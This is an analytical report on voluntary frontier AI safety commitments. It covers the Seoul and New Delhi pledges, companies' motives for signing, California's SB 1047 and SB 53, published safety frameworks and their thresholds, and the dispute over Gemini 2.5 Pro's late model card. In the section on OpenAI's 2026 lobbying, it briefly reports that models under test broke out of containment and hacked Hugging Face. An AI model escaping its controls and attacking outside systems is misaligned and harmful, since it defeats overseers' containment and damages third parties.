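Regulators use management-based rules when they cannot measure results well, which also makes it hard to tell whether the rules are working. In food safety they get some feedback, because inspectors can test samples and people who eat bad meat fall ill. With severe risks, there may be no sign that a company is managing them badly until a catastrophe happens, so years without one would not show whether the company was careful or lucky.

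Research on other industries cannot settle whether a management-based approach would work for AI. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) found relatively few empirical studies of the approach and surprisingly little effort to synthesize their results. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Starobin, 2020), a later chapter that drew on the available research, still described the approach as having both advantages and disadvantages and as depending on the right conditions. Neither work offers a general success rate that could be applied to AI companies.

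The Seoul procedures can still be useful. A company that has to test for a danger may find it, and may then act on it even when no rule requires it to. But a safety framework is evidence of how a company plans to behave, and someone outside the company would have to test its models to learn whether they are any safer.

### What the companies promised in New Delhi

On 19 February 2026 India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, another set of voluntary company pledges. He introduced two commitments and then read out four, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), but the last two only restated the second.

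Under the commitment on "real-world AI usage", companies will publish anonymised and aggregated findings about how people use their systems. India's IT ministry wants this evidence for policy on jobs, skills, productivity and economic change. *The Big Picture* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy The Asia Group, has the fullest account and gives the deadline as the next summit, due in Geneva in 2027. It adds that companies should report progress through existing channels such as the G7 Hiroshima process reporting framework.

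Under the commitment on "multilingual and contextual evaluations", companies will work with governments and local groups on datasets and benchmarks to test how well their systems perform in languages and cultures that AI developers have neglected. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) reports that the companies keep "flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies".

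Both pledges govern procedure. A company that publishes its usage data keeps its promise whether the data show new jobs or mass redundancies. In the second pledge, the companies promised only to strengthen their evaluations, although Vaishnaw described its aim as ensuring that AI works effectively across languages, which would be a result. A company could test its model in Tamil, find that it performs badly and release it unchanged without breaking its promise.

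The New Delhi promises are easier for outsiders to check than the Seoul ones in one respect, because anyone will be able to see whether each company has published findings on usage by the time of the Geneva summit. It will be harder to judge whether the findings are useful, since each company chooses what to count and how far to aggregate it.

The Asia Group names seven global companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four Indian ones (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket). Vaishnaw called twelve people to the stage, so the list may be incomplete, or one company may have sent two people. All seven global companies had signed at Seoul. The other nine of the original sixteen, including xAI, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai, are not on the list, and no Chinese company is. According to Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*,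 the summit fell in the week of the Chinese New Year and China was all but absent.

None of the accounts of the New Delhi commitments mentions severe risk, thresholds or a point at which a company would stop. Perrigo noted that the commitments made no overt reference to the earlier summits' work on the dangers of AI. Testing in more languages could be relevant to those dangers, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language, but the companies and the Indian government presented it as a way to make AI useful to more people. This matched the summit as a whole. Singh, in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie Endowment collection, describes how its emphasis had moved to spreading the technology and using it for development.

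People who wanted more from the summit disagreed about how much this mattered. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, told Nolan (2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*) that having any commitments at all was a good sign, and he hoped they would begin a process leading to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, said that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control over AI more urgently than ever, but that none of it had reached the official outcome.

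More promises like those made in New Delhi would not be enough to fulfill Russell's hope, because companies can keep promises to measure and report without agreeing to limit anything. The seven global companies are still signatories to the Seoul commitments, so their New Delhi promises add to paragraph IV of those commitments. The four Indian companies were not among the sixteen at Seoul, and their New Delhi promises do not require them to set a threshold.

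## Why did the companies sign?

Companies risked little by signing at Seoul, because each could set its own threshold and faced no penalty for missing it. But a signatory without a framework had nine months to write one, and critics could quote the published standard against any company that signed. The companies' reasons for signing affect how long the promise is likely to last. A company that signed to please a host government may lose interest when the government changes, while one that fears a catastrophe has a reason to continue.

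There are six plausible motives, and each predicts something about how a company would behave before and after signing.

| Motive | What the company gains | What we should see if this was the main motive |
|---|---|---|
| Little change from existing practice | Credit for what it already does | Companies with frameworks sign and the rest hold back |
| Heading off or shaping law | A weaker case for a statute, or a statute that resembles its own policy | It cites its pledges to legislators and asks for them to count as compliance |
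| Relations with governments | Goodwill, and help from official testers | It opens its models to public institutes and supports their funding |
| Reputation | A sign of responsibility that customers and staff can see | It does most where outsiders are looking |
| Assurance about rivals | Competitors accept the same burden | It presses for more signatories, then for binding rules with outside checks |
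| Concern about risk | A lower chance of disaster | It acts before anyone asks and accepts costs that nobody would notice |

### Three theories of voluntary programmes

Economists and political scientists studied voluntary programmes long before the AI pledges, mostly in polluting industries. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains how such a programme can prevent a law. Suppose a law would be worth $10 million to the public and a campaign for it would cost $6 million, so the campaign is worth running. If firms voluntarily provide $5 million of the benefit, the law would add only $5 million, which is less than the campaign would cost. The firms then avoid the law by providing half of its benefit. The paper also found that a greater threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, led American factories to release fewer toxic chemicals.

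In this model the firms have to deliver something real, because an empty promise would leave the case for a law as strong as before. This pressure is weaker in AI, because campaigners can look up a factory's chemical releases but cannot easily tell how much safer a framework has made a model. A promise might therefore reduce the demand for a law without reducing much risk.

*New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) studied self-regulation in the European plastics and paper industries. "Hierarchy" here means a government's power to command, and its "shadow" is the threat that it will use that power. Industries are more willing to regulate themselves when they expect legislators to do it otherwise. The British hosts of the Seoul commitments posed little threat of this kind, since Sunak had refused to rush into regulation. The threat came instead from the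 EU, which gave its AI Act final approval on the day the companies signed; from California, where a bill on frontier models was before the legislature; and from the White House, which had already described its own list of commitments as a bridge to government action.

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) treats a voluntary programme as a club whose members take on a burden to join and gain a good reputation that outsiders cannot use. Its example is ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that requires an outside auditor to certify each plant. The study found that certification improved American plants' compliance with air pollution rules. But if careless firms can join and stay, the public has no reason to trust the club's reputation. The Seoul commitments provide for no auditor and no expulsion, so the theory predicts a modest gain in reputation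 at best.

### Did the pledge only describe existing practice?

The commitments largely matched what three signatories were already doing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before they signed, and OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed the commitments as a way to spread practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year", according to the UK government. OpenAI (2024) described the earlier White House commitments similarly, telling a California senator in an August 2024 letter that their provisions had "reinforced our existing practices".

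The other thirteen had no such framework, yet they also signed. The small burden of signing explains why companies did not refuse, but they still needed something to gain.

Some evidence also suggests that companies were not already doing everything on the White House list when they signed it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the list into 30 yes-or-no tests and scored the 16 companies that had accepted it by July 2024, using what they had disclosed by the end of that year. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple, the last to join, scored 13%. If the companies had signed only what they were already doing, the scores should have been higher and closer together.

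Protection of model weights had the lowest average score, 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The low scores could mean that companies cared mainly about their image and neglected work that outsiders cannot see. But they could also mean that careful companies kept quiet about their security to avoid helping thieves, since Wang and colleagues could count only what was public.

### The fight over SB 1047

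California's Senate Bill 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, was the first serious test of how the signatories would treat a law on the same subject as their pledges. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in 2024 that the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, roughly ten times the computing power of any model then in existence. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of damage around $500 million.

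Signatories took different sides on the bill. Google warned that it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Meta warned that it would deter innovation, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a letter on 21 August 2024, three months after the Seoul signing. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic had earlier offered to support it if the senator amended it. In its letter, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version went about halfway to what it had asked for and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain.

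Opponents did use voluntary commitments in their arguments. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), writing for a coalition that included the technology trade groups TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, asked Newsom for a veto. It cited its members' support for the White House commitments as proof that they favoured safe development, and argued that the federal government was already acting. OpenAI listed the same commitments among the federal and international efforts that it said a state law would disrupt.

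This fits the pre-emption theory, but imperfectly. OpenAI's main argument was about which government should regulate. It wrote that it supported federal regulation, and it put the voluntary commitments alongside President Biden's executive order and bills in Congress. It also cited the Seoul Declaration, which governments had signed, but not the Seoul commitments, which it had signed itself. If OpenAI had signed at Seoul mainly to gain an argument against legislation, this letter was an obvious place to use it.

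When OpenAI opposed his bill, Wiener replied that it asked the companies to do what they had already committed to do, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. A pledge can therefore strengthen the case for a law, because a company that has promised to test its models finds it awkward to argue that testing is unreasonable.

But Wiener's reply left out a difference that mattered to the companies. The Seoul text lets a company decide what risk is intolerable and whether its model poses it, whereas SB 1047 would have let the state challenge both judgements. A company could sincerely accept the first arrangement and oppose the second, for instance because it feared liability for what a stranger did with its model. The opposition to the bill shows that several signatories valued the discretion the pledge left them, but not that they signed in order to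 keep it, since the lobbying came afterwards. Companies may not have recognised the pledge's advantages until August.

### SB 53 and requests for credit

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and Wiener returned in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53. Its main requirement was that large developers write, publish and follow their own safety policies, which was close to what the Seoul signatories had promised. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that the bill set no particular standards for these policies.

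If the signatories had objected only to the heavier parts of SB 1047, SB 53 should have been easier for them to accept. The Chamber of Commerce had told Newsom that it would support a bill "next year", perhaps one based on federal safety standards. By July 2025 the Chamber and its technology allies opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it, and two other business groups opposed it outright. They had some grounds, because SB 53 went beyond the Seoul text by requiring companies to report serious incidents and by protecting whistleblowers, and the committee was proposing annual outside audits from 2030. Trade groups also speak for many firms that never signed anything at Seoul. Even so, the episode suggests that part of the objection was to legal force itself.

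OpenAI then made the clearest request for voluntary agreements to count as compliance. On 11 August 2025 its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), asked Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had either signed a parallel framework, such as the EU Code of Practice, or entered a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the EU Code.

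The EU Code, one of the two routes, is voluntary but backed by a binding law. The other route was a federal testing agreement, which a company negotiates with an agency and which need not cover the same ground as a state law. Under Lehane's proposal, a company that let federal experts test its models for dangerous knowledge of weapons might have satisfied California without publishing a safety policy. He argued that federal and European frameworks could support tests that a state could not run, including tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise.

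This is strong evidence that in 2025 OpenAI wanted to shape regulation, in particular by replacing state duties with arrangements it had already accepted. It is weaker evidence about its motives in May 2024, because the letter came fifteen months after Seoul and Lehane did not ask for credit for the Seoul commitments.

By contrast, Anthropic became the first large AI company to back SB 53, as KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that Anthropic already did what the bill would require. Supporting the law therefore required little change from Anthropic, so its support is only weak evidence of its motives.

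### Rivals

Anthropic's own reason concerned competition. It wrote that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar policies, but that without a law, labs might face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It said SB 53 would create "a level playing field".

Some statements at Seoul suggest the same motive. Makanju wanted "broader implementation" of safety practices, and Tom Lue of Google DeepMind expected the commitments to establish best practices "among leading developers". Companies that had already spent money on frameworks had an obvious interest in others doing the same.

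Yet the pledge suited this purpose poorly, because a rival could comply by setting a lax threshold and no inspector would object. xAI had signed at Seoul, but in 2026 a Google DeepMind employee who favoured government intervention asked a Business Insider reporter, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

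A company that wanted assurance about its rivals should therefore have welcomed a law with outside checks. Anthropic welcomed one, with reservations. Google and OpenAI also had frameworks, but both objected to SB 1047, and OpenAI did not support SB 53 before it passed. Either assurance about rivals was at most a secondary motive for them, or they thought a California law was the wrong way to get it.

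### Governments, customers and staff

Companies may have wanted help from government testers as well as government approval. Those testers know what a dangerous answer looks like, and they may know classified facts about weapons that no company could lawfully collect. OpenAI's conduct fits this motive. In its letter against SB 1047, the company mentioned that it had endorsed a bill in Congress to give the US AI Safety Institute legal backing, and a year later it recommended the institute's successor to Newsom. But after Bletchley, most of the developers that had promised the British institute early access were slow to provide it. They should have been quicker if access to testers had been the main attraction.

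For some newcomers, the relationship itself probably mattered more. The Technology Innovation Institute belongs to the Abu Dhabi government, so its promise to two foreign governments was also a small act of diplomacy. Kiril Evtimov of G42, another Emirati signatory, said the company was "proud to join this coalition". Appearing alongside OpenAI and Google was worth more to companies that foreign officials knew less well, as club theory would suggest.

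OpenAI may have needed good publicity, however. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) noted that the signing came days after OpenAI confirmed it had disbanded its team working on the long-term dangers of AI. But sixteen companies and two governments had probably settled most of the text before that week. There is even less evidence that companies signed to win customers or recruits. None of the thirteen companies quoted in the British press release mentioned either, though they would hardly have done so in a government announcement.

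### Concern about the risks

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei signed the experts' May 2023 warning about the risk of extinction from AI before any government had asked for a pledge. All three companies then wrote their own frameworks before the Seoul text required them, which is roughly what one would expect if their leaders' concern was sincere.

A shrewd company would also sign if it expected regulation and wanted to write the first draft of the rules. Opposition to SB 1047 doesn't settle whether a company's concern was sincere, because someone can fear a catastrophe and still think that a particular state bill would do more harm than good. Anthropic itself had wanted many changes to the bill.

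Other signatories seem to have had different risks in mind. In his statement at Seoul, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, praised the growing attention to misinformation, data security, bias and human oversight, and urged that effort go to the risks most likely to cause problems. He did not mention weapons or models that escape control. Nick Clegg of Meta promoted his company's open-source model, Llama 3, and asked governments to streamline their international initiatives, which is a request about regulation. The release has no statement from Mistral AI, Naver or Samsung Electronics.

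### One company, several motives at once

OpenAI's behaviour in August 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate these motives, even when a company explains itself. It asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, so that developers would have to monitor them for serious incidents. Yet OpenAI had lobbied against the bill in 2025, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Next Web reports that the company came to support it only after Newsom signed it.

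The request came a month after OpenAI learned that models it was testing had broken out and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI may have been alarmed, since it was already paying for stronger controls, which it said had caused "great cost and delays". It may also have wanted to repair its reputation. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could work as a "moat" against smaller competitors. OpenAI had written in its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young ones often could not.

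SB 53's revenue threshold weakens the moat explanation. The law requires frameworks only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to a later analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so stricter duties for those developers would spare most start-ups unless the state also lowered the threshold. Kimura thought that both readings could be true, and that the protections might be necessary even if OpenAI profited from them.

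The same difficulty applies to May 2024. The evidence is good enough to reject any single motive for all sixteen companies. It also counts against the idea that they wanted no law at all, since OpenAI supported federal rules and IBM's Christina Montgomery called for "effective regulation" on the day of signing. Anthropic differed from Google and Meta in supporting a state law that bound its rivals, while they fought one. But the evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic acted from fear of AI or fear of being undercut, because either motive would have led to the same letter.

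These motives would lead to different decisions if keeping the promise became expensive. Suppose a signatory found that its most profitable new model exceeded its own threshold and that no safeguard worked. A company that had signed out of concern would hold the model back even if nobody outside knew the test result. One that wanted assurance about rivals would first check what they were doing, and one that had signed for its reputation would consider whether anyone was likely to find out.

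## Did the companies do what they promised?

The only part of the Seoul promise with a deadline was publishing a safety framework, which companies were to do before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. This is the easiest part to check, because a framework is either public or not.

### Who published a framework

*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's running list of the frameworks, had eleven entries in March 2025, a month after the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before they signed. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft and Naver had followed, and xAI had posted a draft. Magic was one of the four companies that joined the pledge later, so ten of the original sixteen signatories had published a framework, or nine if xAI's draft doesn't count.

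The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reached a harsher verdict nine days after the Paris summit opened. It reported that most of the sixteen companies had not met every component of the promise, and it named Meta, xAI and Mistral AI. Meta and xAI both appear on METR's list, which records whether a company has published a document, whereas the Midas Project compared each company's work with the whole promise. METR warns that listing a document does not mean endorsing it.

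By December 2025, METR counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 eventual signatories. NVIDIA was the only addition since March, and xAI had replaced its draft with a finished version. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither. By METR's count, nine signatories had therefore missed the deadline outright, and eight of them still had no framework ten months later.

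The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine large developers, covers only two of the eight, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). It found that neither had a published framework on 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline. Any of the other six may have published one since METR's count. If none has, the total is still twelve.

By December 2025, ten of the twelve North American signatories had published a safety framework, compared with only two of the eight based elsewhere, Naver and G42. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one. The Future of Life Institute points out that Chinese companies work under a system of binding laws and technical standards, which relies less on companies publishing their own policies. A Chinese company without a published framework may therefore still have safety rules. But Zhipu had promised to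 publish one, and the institute's reviewers described its habit of deferring to government guidance as "complete passivity".

Some of the eight might also say that they no longer build frontier AI as the Seoul text defines it. This is a weak excuse, because they signed as frontier developers and the promise to publish made no exception for companies that later fell behind. Still, it is a reason a company could easily give in public.

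### What the twelve frameworks contain

METR also compared the twelve frameworks in December 2025, checking each for nine elements. Three of the nine correspond to the core of the Seoul text: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, a condition under which the company will halt deployment, and one under which it will halt development. Nine frameworks set thresholds, nine have a deployment condition and eight have a development condition, but they are not the same frameworks each time.

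| Companies | Capability thresholds | Halting deployment | Halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

Six companies have frameworks with all three elements, which is half of those that published a framework and 30% of those that signed the pledge. These frameworks also contain the other elements METR looked for, such as security for model weights and a schedule for testing.

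Cohere's framework differs most from the Seoul text. The risks it covers include malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. A company that sells AI to businesses has good reason to plan for these harms, but companies agreed in Seoul to plan for severe risks and to define the point at which those risks become intolerable. A strict reader could therefore take Cohere off the list of twelve.

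Amazon and xAI are a different case because METR found no condition for halting development in either company's framework, although paragraph IV calls for each company to set out in advance what it will do. The last sentence of that paragraph still commits both companies to halting development when safeguards fail.

METR's table records whether an element is present, and the wording behind a "yes" varies widely. Meta writes in its framework that if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". xAI writes of thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". METR counts both as setting thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the quality of the same twelve documents. METR's comparison has also aged, because companies keep rewriting their frameworks. METR compared version 2.2 of Anthropic's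 policy and has since listed version 3.4.

### How companies scored on the White House list

A framework describes what a company intends to do. The closest thing to a systematic check of what companies have done is Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, in which companies scored 53% on average.

The researchers took the wording of each yes-or-no indicator directly from the commitments. For example, the commitment on societal risks became four questions: does the company empower its trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy, and protect children? Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague.

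The researchers left out press reports and leaks, so a company that published nothing about an indicator scored zero on it. But only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. The 53% is therefore best read as the share of promises that companies publicly showed they had kept, and they may have kept more.

But the scoring was generous in other ways. Fourteen companies received full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child protection organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The true figure could therefore be above or below 53%.

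The low average for protecting model weights, 17%, also needs careful reading. The paper's results section gives 22.9%, which cannot be right. Eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two-thirds, so the average could not have been higher than 21%. Some of the companies that scored zero largely do not develop models and so have few weights to protect, but Meta, a major developer, also scored zero. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each described some of their security publicly, which suggests that others could have done so without making theft easier.

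Companies also did poorly on sharing information with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on that indicator, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Companies had accepted this commitment up to 17 months before the study's cut-off date at the end of 2024. The indicator may have been stricter than it looks, since the researchers gave no credit for joining the institute's consortium, which every company on the list had done.

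### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The AI Safety Index is more recent and covers more than the summit pledges. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators. A panel of seven outside experts used this evidence to grade the companies from A+ to F in six areas, and the institute averaged the results. The panel included Stuart Russell, who had spoken hopefully about the New Delhi commitments, and Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing.

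One of the 37 indicators is the Seoul commitments. The table sets the institute's entry on them beside two of its grades.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Framework | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Published, substantially implemented | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Published, implementation in progress | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Published, implementation in progress | C | C |
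| Meta | Yes | Published, substantially implemented | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | Not published | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Not published | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | Published, implementation in progress | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | Not published | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | Not published | F | F |

"Substantially implemented" means that most of the policies and safeguards in the framework are in operation. The institute bases Anthropic's entry on the company's own survey answer. It acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

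Publishing a framework did not guarantee a good grade. The reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a deployment decision, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". Six months earlier, METR had credited xAI's framework with a condition for halting deployment. xAI may have changed its framework in between, or the reviewers may have wanted more than a statement that the company would halt. Z.ai had no framework but ranked above xAI overall, which the institute attributes largely to Chinese regulation.

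The grades are an imperfect measure of whether companies kept their promises. Panel members could weight the indicators within each area as they liked. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether its leaders endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A company can keep every promise it made at Seoul and still lose marks on both. The ranking is more useful than the letter grades, and it puts the four companies with the fullest frameworks at the top. But according to the institute, even those four have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

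### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model and within days offered it to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. It did so without publishing a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed out that Google had promised the White House a report on each major release and had made similar promises at Seoul. A Google spokesperson told them on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that documents were "forthcoming". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the card would come with the production version.

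The first version of the card appeared 22 days after the release, according to TIME, and included only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with results from specific tests. Google concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. It mentioned outside testers without naming them, and it had not answered Nolan and Kahn's question about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

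On 29 August, in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and other outside testers had checked the model. But Google also told TIME that it gave the institute the model only after releasing it.

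Whether Google broke its word depends on the promise. The signatories promised to report publicly on what their models can do, but the Seoul text sets no deadline, so a late report still meets that promise. Paragraph I requires a company to assess a model before deploying it, which Google says it did. Under the same paragraph, companies have to consider outside evaluators' results only "as appropriate", so it did not clearly require Google to wait for the institute.

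PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* relies on paragraph I and on paragraph VIII, under which companies must explain how governments and others take part in assessing their risks, if they do. The case under paragraph VIII is stronger, because journalists asked Google about this directly in April and got no answer then. An answer came five months after the release. Google's conduct fits even less well with the Bletchley agreement, which it had also joined and which covered testing before and after release.

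The "experimental" label matters because the Seoul text does not define deployment. Google could treat a public trial as a stage before deployment, while the parliamentarians could reasonably reply that a model open to anyone with a Google account is deployed. Their letter asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public gets access, to set a timetable for safety reports and to name its outside testers. The text Google had signed arguably required only the last of these.

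Other companies also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later. It published no report for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many tests. Researchers criticised Meta's report on Llama 4 for its lack of detail. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no report on it by the end of August. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that the group had concentrated on Google because it was close by, with DeepMind's headquarters in London. The letter is therefore not evidence that Google was worse than its rivals.

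### How much of this did the pledge cause?

A company may keep a promise by doing what it already planned to do. Companies had published three frameworks before they signed the Seoul pledge, so the pledge cannot have caused those three.

For the others, the best evidence that the pledge mattered is timing. Between the signing in May 2024 and March 2025, eight companies published a framework or a draft for the first time. In the next nine months, only NVIDIA did. If these companies had been writing frameworks purely for their own reasons, the number of new ones would probably not have dropped so sharply just after the Paris summit. Every company willing to publish may have done so by then, but that would not explain why they all finished at about the same time.

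Only seven of the thirteen original signatories that had no framework when they signed went on to publish one. Three of those, G42, Meta and Microsoft, included thresholds and both conditions for halting, which are the full core of what the Seoul text describes. So the pledge can account for at most seven new frameworks among the original signatories, and some of these might have appeared anyway. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had published safety policies before Bletchley, and METR had been promoting the idea of a safety framework since 2023. The pledge probably did more to set the publication date, and to add thresholds to policies that some companies already had, than to start companies thinking about safety.

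The seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed that September scored 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to comply before the study's cut-off date. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the early signatories were already doing. In that case, a good score shows that a company was behaving well when it signed, but is little evidence that signing changed anything. The researchers recommended that future signatories publish a report after six months on what they had done under each commitment, partly so that outsiders could see whether anything had changed. The Seoul text does not require such a report.

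Another comparison is with companies that never signed, but it is weak evidence of the pledge's effect. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud made no promise at Seoul and have published no framework, while five of the seven signatories in the Future of Life Institute's index have. But both non-signatories are Chinese, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that did sign, has not published one either, so nationality explains the difference at least as well as the pledge does.

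Since 2025, legal duties have also made it harder to tell whether companies improved their frameworks because of their pledges. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The Seoul deadline had passed more than a year earlier, so the law is the likelier reason for these improvements.

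The pledge's influence is easier to trace in the Gemini case. The parliamentarians could quote the pledge, and Google responded by defending its record under it. Google had earlier left a press question about government testing unanswered, but it now told TIME which outside groups had tested the model and when the British institute had received it. By then, people had been using the model for five months.

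## Do thresholds that companies set for themselves hold them back?

A threshold restrains a company only if a model reaches it, the company's tests detect this, and the company then does what it promised. Several models reached thresholds in 2026, so it is now possible to compare what companies did with what their documents promised.

### From a feared attack to a decision

Biological weapons, which most of the frameworks cover, are a good example of how a threshold works. A company starts with a threat scenario, a plausible account of how a model could contribute to a catastrophe. METR quotes one from Meta's framework, in which small groups of people with low or moderate skills become able to succeed at complex biological work.

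The company then sets the threshold at the capability a model would need for this to happen. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels for each type of risk. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones.

Testers can't let volunteers build a weapon to see whether a model helps, so they use safer substitutes. They ask the model questions written by biologists and compare its answers with those of experts, or they run an uplift trial, which measures how much better novices do on a related task with the model than without it. Anthropic ran uplift trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and also tested how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. Companies then have to interpret the results. OpenAI judged that its Deep Research tool, before the company added safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully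 helping novices, which put it just below the threshold.

If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards. These may include tighter security for the weights, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring users, and limiting the most sensitive abilities to vetted users. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches its High threshold. For a model that reaches its Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development.

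The final step is deciding whether the safeguards are good enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process, with no vote for anyone outside the company.

### One danger, four thresholds

METR compared the companies' wording in December 2025. Companies keep revising these documents, and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy shown in the table. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

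| Company | Lower level | Higher level | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help that enables a novice with basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat | Critical: enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the engineering of a threat without human help | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift level 1: help to people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | None | A world without generative AI |
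| Anthropic | CBRN-3: significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making or obtaining weapons and deploying them | CBRN-4: substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Not stated |
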